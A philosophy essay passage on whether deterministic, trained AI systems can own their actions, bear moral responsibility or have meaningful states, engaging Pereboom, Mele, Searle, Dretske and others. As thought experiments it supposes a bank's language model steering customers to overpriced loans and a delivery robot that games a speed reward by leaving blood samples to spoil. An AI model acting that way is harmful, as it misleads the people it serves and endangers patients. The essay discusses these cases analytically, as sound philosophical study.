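Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue for a closed space in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Their argument concerns *affordances*, the opportunities or obstacles that an organism's surroundings present to it, such as the uses of an object. On their view, nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance or deduce a new use from the old ones. Knowing that an engine block holds pistons, for example, does not tell you that you could use it to crack a coconut.

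Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block that has been used as a paperweight. If the robot's designer gave it suitable concepts, such as hardness and sharp corners, it might work out what to do. Otherwise, they think it could not get beyond the concepts it has, whereas an organism could. They conclude that only organisms can make use of new affordances, and that artificial general intelligence is impossible within the present algorithmic approach.

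In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) relies on Jaeger to reach a similar conclusion, that no AI system can have genuine agency. Azadi's strongest kind of sourcehood requires a "non-prestatable action space", meaning that nobody could list the agent's actions before they occur.

It may be impossible to list every use of an engine block, but a program may still be able to find a new one. Suppose the robot's arm has six joints, and each joint has ten positions. The arm then has a million postures and 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 20 postures. The programmer has defined this space without listing anything in it. If the arm can crack a coconut with the block in 20 movements, at least one of those sequences does it. A program that tried movements in a good simulation might find such a sequence without any concept of a hammer. The robot's space is closed if we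 describe it by joint positions, but nobody has a list of everything the robot could use those positions to do. The same is true of a person typing on a keyboard with a hundred keys.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that no program can try 10¹²⁰ sequences, so it needs some idea of which ones are relevant. They could add that a programmer had to tell it what counts as an open coconut. The first objection is a serious difficulty, but it concerns how well a program can search, which learning can improve. The second is about a fixed objective, not a closed space.

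Neural networks also form internal representations that nobody defined. A language model might suggest cracking a coconut with an engine block, even though no programmer gave it a list of uses. That would be weak evidence against Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, because the model was trained on a huge amount of text in which people improvise with tools, and perhaps on the three researchers' own paper. A better test would use objects that did not exist when the model was trained.

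Azadi's own definitions make it hard to draw the line between organisms and computers. The paper's minimal agent has one function that gives its next state from its present state and input, and another that maps its state to an action in "the set of possible actions". These are the f and g of an ordinary digital machine. The definition of a living agent adds biological conditions, such as using energy to maintain itself, but keeps both functions and the set of actions. If the set can contain actions that nobody could have listed, then a computer's set might contain them too. If it cannot, the model does not fit organisms as Azadi describes them.

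Azadi also claims that some deterministic systems keep generating new information. In a computationally irreducible system, each step is supposed to add a constant amount that no shorter description can capture. But given the system's rule and starting state, we can describe its first million steps by adding only the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits, even though working out those steps may take a long time. For a learner, the description would also have to include the lessons. Azadi limits the claim to observers with bounded resources, who may indeed learn something new by watching, but this is compatible with everything in the numbered argument.

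Azadi, in *Naturalizing Free Will*, puts more weight on how organisms maintain themselves. An organism continually rebuilds the parts and processes it needs to survive, and on this view that gives it goals of its own. Digital robots, by contrast, often work by "discrete, predetermined steps". "Predetermined" can mean that a step follows from a rule or that someone decided the outcome in advance. Each step of the one-weight learner follows from a rule, but nobody had decided before the lessons which way it would turn. Lack of self-maintenance may be a good reason to think that a robot's goals are not its own, but it would be an equally good reason if the robot ran on quantum noise, so the argument does not depend on the update rule.

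### Who can see the table

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders set three conditions for agency, the last of which seems to give learning a special role. An agent must respond to its surroundings, be able to change its state without an outside stimulus, and be *adaptable*, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. The proof above appears to rule out adaptability, since f never changes.

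Floridi and Sanders avoid this result by making their conditions relative to a level of abstraction, which is a choice of what an observer takes into account. One system they discuss is a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stood for a board position and held coloured beads for the possible moves. An operator drew a bead at random to select a move. After the machine won, he added beads of the colours it had played, and after it lost, he took some out.

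An observer who watches one game sees only a series of moves, but over a hundred games she sees the machine change how it plays. If she also looks inside the boxes, she finds that the rule for adding and removing beads has been the same since the first game. Floridi and Sanders recognise the general point that if an observer can see that a system stores its rules as part of its state, a change in those rules is just another change of state.

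The machine is therefore adaptable at one level and follows an unchanging rule at another, and both descriptions are correct. Its adaptability does not count against premise 2, because the premise requires only one level at which state and input fix the output. Floridi and Sanders do not use adaptability to argue against the premise either. According to List, they require human-like internal states for free will, and argue that something could be a moral agent without free will or mental states.

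In *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (2008), Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf picture an artificial agent as controlled by a table, and distinguish the user's view of the agent from the designer's. The designer can see the table and whether the agent can modify it. They argue that an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, however it appears to its users, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They think the designer would keep a strong moral responsibility even if the agent could modify its whole table.

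A user often cannot tell which kind of table an agent has. Suppose a nurse notices that the delivery robot has begun to avoid corridor A after lunch. The robot may have changed an entry in its table because the corridor was crowded. Or it may have a table that cannot change and has always contained an instruction to avoid any corridor that was crowded on the two previous days. Turing demonstrated how little a user can find out with a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict how it would answer new numbers.

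The distinction between the tables also depends on the level of description, even for the designer. A fully modifiable table is part of the agent's state, and the processor that modifies it follows a rule that the agent cannot modify. So if an unmodifiable table at any level were enough to rule out moral agency, no program could be a moral agent, and the distinction between kinds of table would not matter. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's conclusion about designers avoids this problem, because a designer who releases a machine that can rewrite its table has chosen to release it, whichever level we use to describe the machine.

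### How current models learn

Engineers train a language model with a much larger version of the one-weight rule. A program measures the model's errors on a batch of text and adjusts billions of weights to reduce them. Most such programs also store running averages of earlier adjustments, which affect later ones and so are part of the state. After training, developers usually freeze the weights, so every user gets the same ones and conversations do not change them.

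The model can still learn something within a conversation. If a user invents five words and gives their meanings, the model can often use them correctly in its next answer. Its weights haven't changed, but the state now includes the text of the conversation. Some services also save notes and add them to later conversations, which changes the model's input but not its weights.

This kind of learning may involve an update rule that nobody wrote. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) shows that, in simplified versions of the networks behind language models, one layer with suitable weights can use examples in its input to perform the same kind of downhill step as the one-weight learner. Small networks of this kind, trained on simple numerical problems, came to behave in much the same way. If large models do something similar, training has produced a second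 learning procedure inside the frozen weights. The experiments do not show how much of a large model's learning works like this.

Researchers have built models whose weights keep changing after training, an approach called *continual learning*. *Titans* (2025), from Google Research, describes a network with a memory module that adjusts its own weights as it reads. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a group at MIT had a model write its own training examples and, in some experiments, choose settings such as the size of each weight adjustment. Another program then changed the model's weights accordingly, and the researchers used the results to train the model to write better examples. This model influences its own update rule, as the learner with the adjustable r does, but the surrounding program still determines how its choices take effect.

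Models now also help write the programs that train other models. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The figure is the company's own and covers code in general, not just training code. When Claude writes part of a training program, it helps determine its successor's update rule. A single function for the whole process would have to cover both models, the training software and the engineers who decide which code to use. If the engineers' decisions are treated as inputs, the rest of the process can follow one fixed rule, like any other learner. If the engineers are part of the system, nobody knows whether it is deterministic, because that depends on whether their brains are.

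## Whether a trained system's actions can be its own

The two copies of the delivery robot turn in opposite directions at the "wet floor" sign because the engineers trained them on different lessons, which gave them different weights. It is therefore unclear whether each turn is the robot's own doing or the engineers'. This is a question about sourcehood, and the fixed update rule does not settle it. Philosophers have mostly approached it through stories in which someone secretly determines another person's character.

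### Professor Plum in four versions

Derk Pereboom's *four-case argument* compares four versions of a murder. In each, Professor Plum reasons selfishly and decides to kill White. He approves of the desire that he acts on, no irresistible urge drives him, and the same kind of reasoning would have led him to spare White if his reasons had been different in certain ways. He therefore meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. The versions differ in where his selfish reasoning comes from:

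1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee the decision.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life, intending that he would reason this way in these circumstances.
3. Plum grew up in a selfish community that taught him to reason this way.
4. Plum grew up in an ordinary deterministic world, and nobody planned the result.

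In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom describes the first case in detail and says Plum is not responsible in it. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next matters to responsibility. If he is right, Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes the principle behind these steps as treating like cases alike. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he decides in all four cases.

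The responsibility in question is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls *basic desert*. Someone responsible in this sense deserves blame just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her would do any good. Pereboom can deny that Plum deserves blame and still think that others may ask Plum to explain himself and may protect themselves from him.

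### Diana and the zygote

Alfred Mele's *zygote argument* needs only one story, which De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, include in their survey. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, so she can work out which zygote would grow into a man who will bring the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. It develops into Ernie, who grows up, deliberates, and thirty years later does what Diana planned. The argument has two premises:

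1. Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility distinguishes Ernie from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

It follows that ordinary people in a deterministic universe are not free or responsible either. Diana does all her work before Ernie is born, so a compatibilist can't object that she tampered with his decision or overrode his judgement.

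### A trained model in Plum's place

A bank might use a language model to advise its customers. One day the model recommends an overpriced loan to a customer who would be better off with a cheaper one. Each version of Plum has a counterpart:

| Case | Plum | The bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists press a button before he reasons | An engineer alters the network's internal activity just before it answers |
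| 2 | Scientists programmed him at the start of his life | The bank trained it from the start to favour overpriced loans |
| 3 | A selfish community brought him up | Staff who rated its practice answers tended to prefer the ones that earned the bank more |
| 4 | Ordinary causes produced his character | An accidental pattern in its training text produced the preference, and nobody noticed |

Unlike Diana, the bank cannot foresee every customer, but it can test a copy of the model on a typical customer before releasing it.

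The comparison can test whether training matters only if we suppose that the model has the same abilities as Plum and really weighs reasons. Otherwise, a reader may feel that the model is not responsible in any of the four cases just because it wants nothing and understands nothing about debt. That may be correct, but it has nothing to do with training.

The argument also needs fewer steps for machines. With people, Pereboom has to argue from strange cases to the ordinary one, and a compatibilist may resist at any step. A trained model is usually already in a situation like Case 2 or Case 3. Someone who thinks Plum is responsible only in Case 4 could therefore deny that most trained models are responsible, but she would be objecting to how they got their goals, not to determinism.

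De Marco and Cyr describe a case that separates the two objections. Paru is a gentle person until manipulators replace her values overnight. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin, or fall unconscious, and she kills the first. Many people would still say that she is not responsible. Similarly, the bank would be just as responsible for the model's advice if it added a quantum random source that picked between two overpriced loans.

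Cases like Paru's mainly concern changes to an existing agent. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed indeterministic version of a story like Ernie's, and they think it is hard to construct one that meets libertarian conditions but in which the victim still seems not to be responsible. The philosopher Mickelson nevertheless thinks that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself in the way that freedom requires, and that deterministic laws have nothing to do with it. If freedom does require this kind of self-creation, people have no more of it than trained models do, whether or not the world is deterministic.

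### Looking only at the present agent

Some compatibilists answer that Plum and Ernie are responsible. Harry Frankfurt held that how freely a person acts does not depend on where her motives came from. On a view like his, it is enough that the agent now responds to reasons and stands behind her choice. An investigator would then need to examine only the bank's present model, not how it was trained.

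This reply conflicts with what most people feel about Case 1. Michael McKenna tries to reduce the conflict by going through the cases in reverse. He thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about Case 4, since the dispute is about whether an ordinary determined person can be responsible. If the differences between the cases don't matter, that person should also be undecided about Case 1. McKenna also points to people who change radically without choosing to, as some new parents and religious converts report. We don't usually deny that a new mother's kindness to her baby is her own just because she never planned to become so devoted.

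McKenna's reversal shows that the four cases alone do not force anyone to give up compatibilism. But ignoring history altogether has an awkward result for machines. Suppose the bank's model recommends the cheapest loan on Monday, and overnight the bank replaces its weights with ones that favour overpriced loans. If only the present matters, Tuesday's bad advice belongs to the model as fully as Monday's good advice did. As a compromise for people, McKenna has suggested that victims of manipulation are responsible for what they do afterwards but not for the character they act from.

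### Values that bypass the agent

Other compatibilists think history matters. Mele supports this view with a story about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but after years of careful reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed, which gives her Ann's values and removes any that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks about it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although nothing in their present psychology explains the difference.

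The difference is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. If the dean had persuaded her, she could have weighed his reasons and rejected them. Mele holds that a value is authentically someone's own only if she is not compelled to have it, unless she arranged the compulsion herself. A value is compelled only if the agent's psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Someone who asks a hypnotist to make her love exercise has arranged her own compulsion, so that love can still be authentically hers.

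Bypassing can also happen without a manipulator. In another case that De Marco and Cyr discuss, an electromagnetic storm over Natalie's house changes her values overnight, just as brainwashers might. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco defends views that focus on whether the change bypassed the person's control against views that focus on whether somebody caused it. If he is right, a memory fault that changed the bank model's weights could undermine its ownership of its advice as much as a dishonest engineer could.

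De Marco and Cyr point out that bypassing does not explain what is wrong in Ernie's case, because he had no capacities for Diana to bypass. A compatibilist who relies on bypassing must therefore accept that Ernie may be responsible, or find another difference between him and ordinary people. John Martin Fischer thinks Plum is responsible when the manipulation happens at the beginning of his life, as in Case 2, but not when it happens just before the decision, as in Case 1. He thinks the reasoning that produces the action in Case 1 is not Plum's own.

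Pereboom replies that brief outside influences do not usually stop people's reasoning from being their own. A bad smell can make someone judge others more harshly, and good news can make her more generous. He therefore adds numbers to Case 1. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units of selfishness are just enough to make Plum kill White, and they add exactly 15. If Plum had just received a pay rise, it would have taken 16, so he would have spared White. Plum still responds to his circumstances, and the button influences him no more abruptly than good news would. If this is right, Fischer has to say that Plum is responsible in Case 1 too, or explain why the button undermines responsibility when a bad smell does not.

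### Rules, training and later experience

Mele's condition gives different results for different ways of shaping the delivery robot, again supposing that the robot can weigh reasons.

A programmer might write a rule that speed always comes before quiet, and store it where the robot cannot change it. The robot did not arrange for the rule to be fixed and cannot remove it, so the rule is not authentically its own. But if the robot could delete the rule, compared it with its other goals and kept it, Mele's condition would not rule out ownership. So the fact that a programmer wrote the rule does not settle whether it is the robot's own.

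Engineers could instead reward fast deliveries during training until the robot's weights favour speed. If training starts from random weights, the robot has no prior values or judgement for the engineers to bypass. Mele has a separate category, *compelled innate* attitudes, for those that an agent has from the start, or acquires before it can control its mental life, and cannot later lose. The preference for speed belongs to this category only if the robot remains unable to lose it.

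A robot that has learned to weigh speed against patients' sleep is in Beth's position if the engineers then retrain it. They may use the same training program as before, but this time it changes values that the robot could have defended. A nurse might achieve the same change by telling the robot that a new drug has to arrive within minutes. The robot could check that reason against what it knows and reject it if it were false, whereas the training program gives it nothing to assess. Both changes can be deterministic, so determinism cannot explain why the retraining is worse.

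The best case for ownership is a robot that keeps learning from its own work. Its choices affect which wards it visits and therefore what it learns, and its existing values can affect what it concludes. But learning from experience is not always different from retraining. If every complaint lowers the weight on speed by a fixed amount, a visitor who complains a hundred times can change the robot's values without giving it a good reason. Engineers could test for this by giving the robot a complaint along with proof that the complaint is false, and checking whether the weight still changes, which would show that the robot's judgement played no part.

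Copying creates a problem for this view that hardly arises for people. Suppose the robot has learned for two years, in ways that Mele would approve of, and the hospital copies its whole memory into a new robot. The two robots respond identically to every situation, but the new one acquired all its values at once and had no say in them. Someone who thinks history matters could say that only the original owns its values, or that the copy inherits the history along with the memory. In the second case, the relevant history belongs to the pattern of information and not to the machine.

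### Hakli and Mäkelä on robots that learn

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, use Mele's account to argue that robots cannot be morally responsible. Earlier critics usually named some capacity robots lack, such as emotion or self-reflection, and roboticists replied that they could build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant robots every capacity anyone thinks moral agency requires. They imagine a conscious robot with emotions that reflects critically on its values and adopts those it thinks have the best support. In their view, it still wouldn't be autonomous, because its reflection starts from a character that engineers gave it.

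Hakli and Mäkelä do not think that learning makes a robot responsible for its actions. A robot with no motives would do nothing, and would not even try to learn, so its makers must give it an objective, such as a reward function to maximise. Hakli and Mäkelä treat that function as one of the robot's basic attitudes. It guides everything the robot later learns, and the robot apparently cannot get rid of it. The attitude is therefore compelled, which undermines the robot's responsibility for the actions that result from it, even those that surprise its designers.

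This argument works best for a robot that keeps calculating its reward while it acts, but many trained models do not. The software that trains a language model calculates the reward, and developers can release the model without that software. Whatever the released model can be said to want depends on its weights and need not match the reward. A model rewarded for polite answers might become attached to politeness, to pleasing users, or to certain stock phrases. Hakli and Mäkelä would have to show that the model cannot shed this attachment, and that does not follow from engineers having chosen the reward.

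### Children and their upbringing

Children do not choose their genes, parents or first values either. If an unchosen starting point ruled out responsibility, no adult would be responsible. List notes that judges do not require a person to have controlled the whole process that formed her character before they hold her legally responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä expect this reply and answer that whether an outside influence is a problem depends on what kind of influence it is. Their example is a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing, he begins to doubt his work, gives up almost everything he believed in, and becomes a peace activist. His upbringing gave him his values but left him able to reject them. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could change in this way.

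The example shows an important difference between the son and a robot with one unchangeable goal. But the son must have changed his mind because of something he already cared about, such as the suffering of his victims. People probably acquire some of their most basic concerns, including an aversion to pain and a need for company, before they can assess them, and may never be able to lose them completely. Hakli and Mäkelä can't exempt these concerns on the grounds that evolution has no intentions, because they accept that a compulsion need not come from an agent. By their standard, some of people's most basic attitudes also seem to be compelled.

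The upbringing reply therefore refutes the claim that any installed starting point rules out autonomy, but it doesn't show that any existing robot is autonomous. Parents usually give a child many competing values and years to revise them, while a company may train a model so that users cannot persuade it to change its goals. If the son could not have responded to any reason to stop killing, his case would look much more like the robot's.

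### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour if they control it and know roughly what it will do. The makers of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do after it adapts to its surroundings. It may therefore be unfair to hold them responsible, but it does not follow that the machine is responsible.

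If the delivery robot learns to save time by leaving blood samples beside a warm air vent, the samples may spoil. No programmer told it to do this, and the nurses could not have known it would. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, add that sharing the responsibility among the people involved may not solve the problem, since even as a group they might lack the necessary knowledge and control. They also reject the proposal that the robot could carry part of the responsibility as a member of a team with humans, because they think only a moral agent could carry any.

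Control can disappear without passing to anyone else. When a kite's string breaks, the person on the ground loses control of the kite, but the kite does not gain control of itself. The robot is less passive than a kite, since its stored experience now guides its actions. Whether it therefore has control depends on whether it meets conditions such as List's or Mele's, and its makers' inability to predict its behaviour does not show that it does.

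The gap may also be smaller than it looks. The hospital could have foreseen that a robot rewarded only for speed would find some harmful way to save time, even if nobody could have guessed which. The hospital would then be responsible for using such a robot without testing where it left the samples. Matthias's argument is strongest for harm that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

### Farnsworth and the self that makes itself

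All these arguments assume that an action could belong to a robot or model. Some scientists think that conventional machines don't meet this condition. In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, Farnsworth (2017) requires "a self to self-determine", which he thinks only a *Kantian whole* can have. This is a system whose parts exist only because of the whole, and his standard example is a bacterium.

For example, suppose molecule X speeds up the reaction that makes Y from nutrients, and Y speeds up the reaction that makes X. Each molecule helps produce the other, although the nutrients come from outside. A Mars rover can drive around for years, but people mined its metals, built its parts and set its goals, so Farnsworth considers it an extension of its makers, like a very sophisticated hammer. He thinks the rover and its design team together might count as a whole, but not the rover alone.

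Farnsworth also requires that more than one option have some probability of happening, and that the agent choose among its options by a process that isn't merely random. The agent must predict the results with a model of itself and judge them by a goal it generates internally. What he calls deep free will also requires a second level of choice, as when someone wants whisky but decides not to act on that desire. He relies on List's distinction between levels for the requirement of several options, so he does not exclude computers just for being system-deterministic.

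Adding a quantum random source to the rover would not make it build its own parts, so it would still fail Farnsworth's first test. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands, 2024) explores a related kind of self-maintenance in the Game of Life, a deterministic cellular automaton like Rule 30. The paper focuses on systems whose processes keep leading from one viable state to another, and it does not require the systems to be alive. On a definition like this, self-maintenance is compatible with determinism.

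Farnsworth gives a plausible account of where an organism ends and its surroundings begin, but it is less clear why an agent must build itself to own its actions. He admits that an organism inherits its most basic goal from its parents rather than choosing it. A patient kept alive by a pacemaker and a dialysis machine did not make either device, yet nobody thinks her decisions belong to the manufacturer. Learning does not help a system meet the requirement that it build itself, because a robot can improve its behaviour for years while a factory still supplies its parts.

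### Organisms and causal structure

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell also begins with living things. In *Free Agents* (2023), he argues that organisms were the first things to act for reasons, because they have to keep themselves going and events can therefore be good or bad for them, as finding food is good for a bacterium. In his view, evolution and experience shape an organism's structure to reflect what has been good or bad for it and its ancestors, so the whole organism, and not just its molecules, causes what it does.

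Unlike Farnsworth, Mitchell thinks physical indeterminism is essential, since it leaves room for the organism to influence what happens. A strictly deterministic robot would fail his test. But in *Naturalising Agent Causation* (2022), he and Henry Potter list this low-level indeterminacy as only one of eight criteria. Others include keeping oneself separate from the surroundings, being active without an outside trigger, working as an integrated whole, and having a history that shapes one's present organisation. Putting noisy chips in the delivery robot might satisfy the indeterminacy criterion, and learning might help with the one about history, but a robot with both could still have nothing at stake in its own survival.

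Giulio Tononi and colleagues (2022) base their objection on how the hardware is connected. They rely on integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness which holds that a system exists in its own right only if it affects itself as a whole in ways that its parts, taken separately, do not. They argue that only something that exists in this way can truly cause its actions. They think that human brains contain such a whole, but that a conventional computer breaks up into many tiny ones, even if its software perfectly imitates a person. On their view, there would then be no one making the computer's decisions.

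This theory does not exclude systems for being deterministic. A standard example of an integrated system, from a 2014 presentation of the theory, is a network of three deterministic logic gates that feed back into one another. Adding random bits to a conventional computer would not make it an integrated whole. Neither would training, because it changes the numbers in memory but not how the circuits are connected. If engineers built the trained network out of physical components connected like neurons, the theory could count it as a whole, even if it gave the same answers as the computer.

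## Whether a deterministic program's states can be about anything

When the delivery robot's camera shows boxes in corridor A, the robot stores a 1 in a particular place in memory. The engineers' manual labels this 1 "corridor A blocked". Like the vending machine's label "one coin held", this label doesn't settle whether the state itself is about anything. This matters for free will because the first of List's three conditions requires beliefs and desires.

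### Original and derived intentionality

A shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it to remind herself to buy milk. Philosophers call this *derived intentionality*, because the list's aboutness comes from the people who write and read it. *Original intentionality* is aboutness that a state has by itself. The shopper's belief that she is out of milk seems to have it, since the belief is about milk even if nobody interprets it.

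Computers clearly have derived intentionality. A spreadsheet is about a company's sales because accountants use it to record them. The dispute is over whether a computer's states could also have original intentionality. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, denied that a program could provide it. He held that the intentionality computers appear to have is only in the minds of the people who program them, supply the input and interpret the output. He suggested that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools extend our purposes, and we talk about them as if they had purposes too.

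### A man who follows rules for Chinese

Searle was responding to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give such answers too, because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories.

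Searle imagined doing the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room with two batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, so he can identify the symbols only by their shapes. When a third batch arrives, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, but he doesn't know this. His answers eventually become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing more than he has in the room, so it doesn't understand the story either.

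The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the more general argument that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic: they operate on symbols by their shape.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

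Searle uses the story of the room to support premise 3. None of the premises is about determinism. If the rule book sometimes listed three acceptable replies and told the man to roll a die, the room would no longer be deterministic, but the man would understand no more Chinese than before. Searle's view also doesn't require brains to be indeterministic. He regarded brains as machines that produce intentionality through their physical and chemical properties, and those properties could follow deterministic laws.

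Learning does not help the man either. The rule book could contain billions of numbers and tell him to adjust them after every conversation. He would then be carrying out a fixed update rule by hand, and could do so for years without finding out what any symbol meant.

### Whether the whole room understands

According to the *systems reply*, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the man, the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. In Searle's view, the man would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so the system wouldn't understand it either.

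This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no system inside him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland disputes that, arguing that parts of our brains may solve equations to catch a cricket ball that most of us couldn't solve ourselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version of the reply in which the running program creates a new mind, distinct from both the man and the room. If someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer doesn't give Searle's height. Any beliefs expressed in the answers would belong to somebody else, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese would not show that this other mind lacks understanding.

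Searle replied that, by this standard, minds would be everywhere. One can describe a stomach as processing information, with food as its input, but nobody thinks it understands anything. He is right that a program with suitable inputs and outputs is weak evidence of a mind. But his opponents don't have to prove that the room understands Chinese to show that his story doesn't rule it out.

Other critics proposed connecting the program to the world, so that a robot with a camera might learn what a hamburger is by seeing one. Searle answered that the camera only sends more symbols. The man in the room could receive them as another batch of writing, and the symbols he sends back could move the robot's legs without his knowing that there was a robot.

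However, a running computer is a physical device as well as a set of rules. David Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't produce a cake. In the delivery robot, light from real boxes causes the 1 in its memory, and the 1 keeps the robot out of a real corridor. A theory that bases content on such connections is consistent with Searle's conclusion as stated, which is about programs by themselves, but it conflicts with his further claim that adding a camera and motors contributes nothing. Fodor thought in 1980 that the right causal connections could give a robot beliefs, but he admitted that nobody knew which connections those were.

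### Prediction as a definition and as evidence

Daniel Dennett thought that the intrinsic intentionality Searle was looking for doesn't exist. When we predict that the robot will take corridor B because it wants to reach the laboratory and believes that corridor A is blocked, we adopt the *intentional stance*. By Dennett's definition, in the version that List quotes, an agent must be "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. He held that all intentionality is derived, including our own, because even when we attribute beliefs to ourselves, we are using a method of prediction and not reporting an intrinsic property. Determinism is no obstacle to intentionality on this view, since it generally makes a system easier to predict.

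Searle objected to any theory on which having beliefs takes so little. John McCarthy had written that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that a belief can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and that the "hunk of metal on the wall" isn't a candidate for having beliefs like these. The word "voluminously" in Dennett's definition may exclude the thermostat, because there is so little to predict about it. But the definition still makes having beliefs depend on how useful it is to attribute them.

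List treats such success only as evidence. He compares it to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. On his view, two machines could behave alike even if only one had beliefs. Dennett's definition rules this out if both machines are equally predictable.

List's revision fits the way we normally think about beliefs. But if predictability is only evidence of a belief, the belief must consist in something else, and List does not say in detail what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Theories based on learning are attempts to explain this.

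### How a meaning could affect what a machine does

The meanings of a deterministic program's states seem to have no effect on what it does. The robot's memory and input already fix its next move, so the 1 would keep it out of corridor A even if it meant nothing. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) answers a general version of this problem by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* makes something happen now, as pressing a switch turns on a lamp. A *structuring cause* explains why the trigger has that effect. In this example, pressing the switch turns on the lamp because an electrician connected the switch to the lamp and not to the fan.

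Dretske thought that meaning can be a structuring cause when a system learns. For example, suppose a small robot has a charger with a lamp above it. One unit in the robot switches on when there is light ahead, and another switches on when the robot's cooling fan is running. Each unit is connected to the wheels by a weight that starts at 0. In the first five trials, engineers start the wheels themselves. If the robot reaches the charger, the weight of each unit that was on rises by 0.2; otherwise it falls by 0.2.

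| Trial | Light unit | Fan unit | Reaches charger | Light weight afterwards | Fan weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Off | On | No | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | On | Off | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | On | On | Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Off | On | No | 0.6 | 0 |

From then on, the robot drives forward by itself whenever the weights of the active units add up to more than 0.5. The light unit can now start the wheels alone, but the fan unit cannot.

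When the robot next drives towards its charger, the triggering cause is the light unit switching on. That unit controls the wheels because, during training, it was on when the charger was ahead. What the unit indicated therefore helps explain the robot's behaviour, even though the whole process, including the training, is deterministic and the weights and input are enough to produce each movement.

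An engineer could also have typed in the weights 0.6 and 0. The robot would behave the same way, but its wiring would then depend on what the engineer believed about the light unit. Any meaning would come from her, as it does with the shopping list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't add, but that we add by using them. His theory still seems to allow real content in an artificial system that acquires the right history by learning. Learning has a much larger role in this theory than in the argument about free will, where a learned weight and a typed one are equally part of the state.

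### Mistakes

A state that is about something can be wrong. For example, someone who sees crumpled paper blowing down the street may take it for a cat. If a state were about whatever caused it, her mental state would be about cats or crumpled paper, and she would have made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* uses this example to show why causes alone don't determine what a state is about.

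Dretske's notion of indication has the same limitation, because a state cannot indicate something falsely. In his strict sense, one state *indicates* another only if, under the relevant conditions, the probability of the second given the first is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates that a person is at the door only as long as nothing else rings it. If squirrels began to ring doorbells because people made them out of nuts, a ring would no longer indicate a person at the door. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since things can fail to perform their functions.

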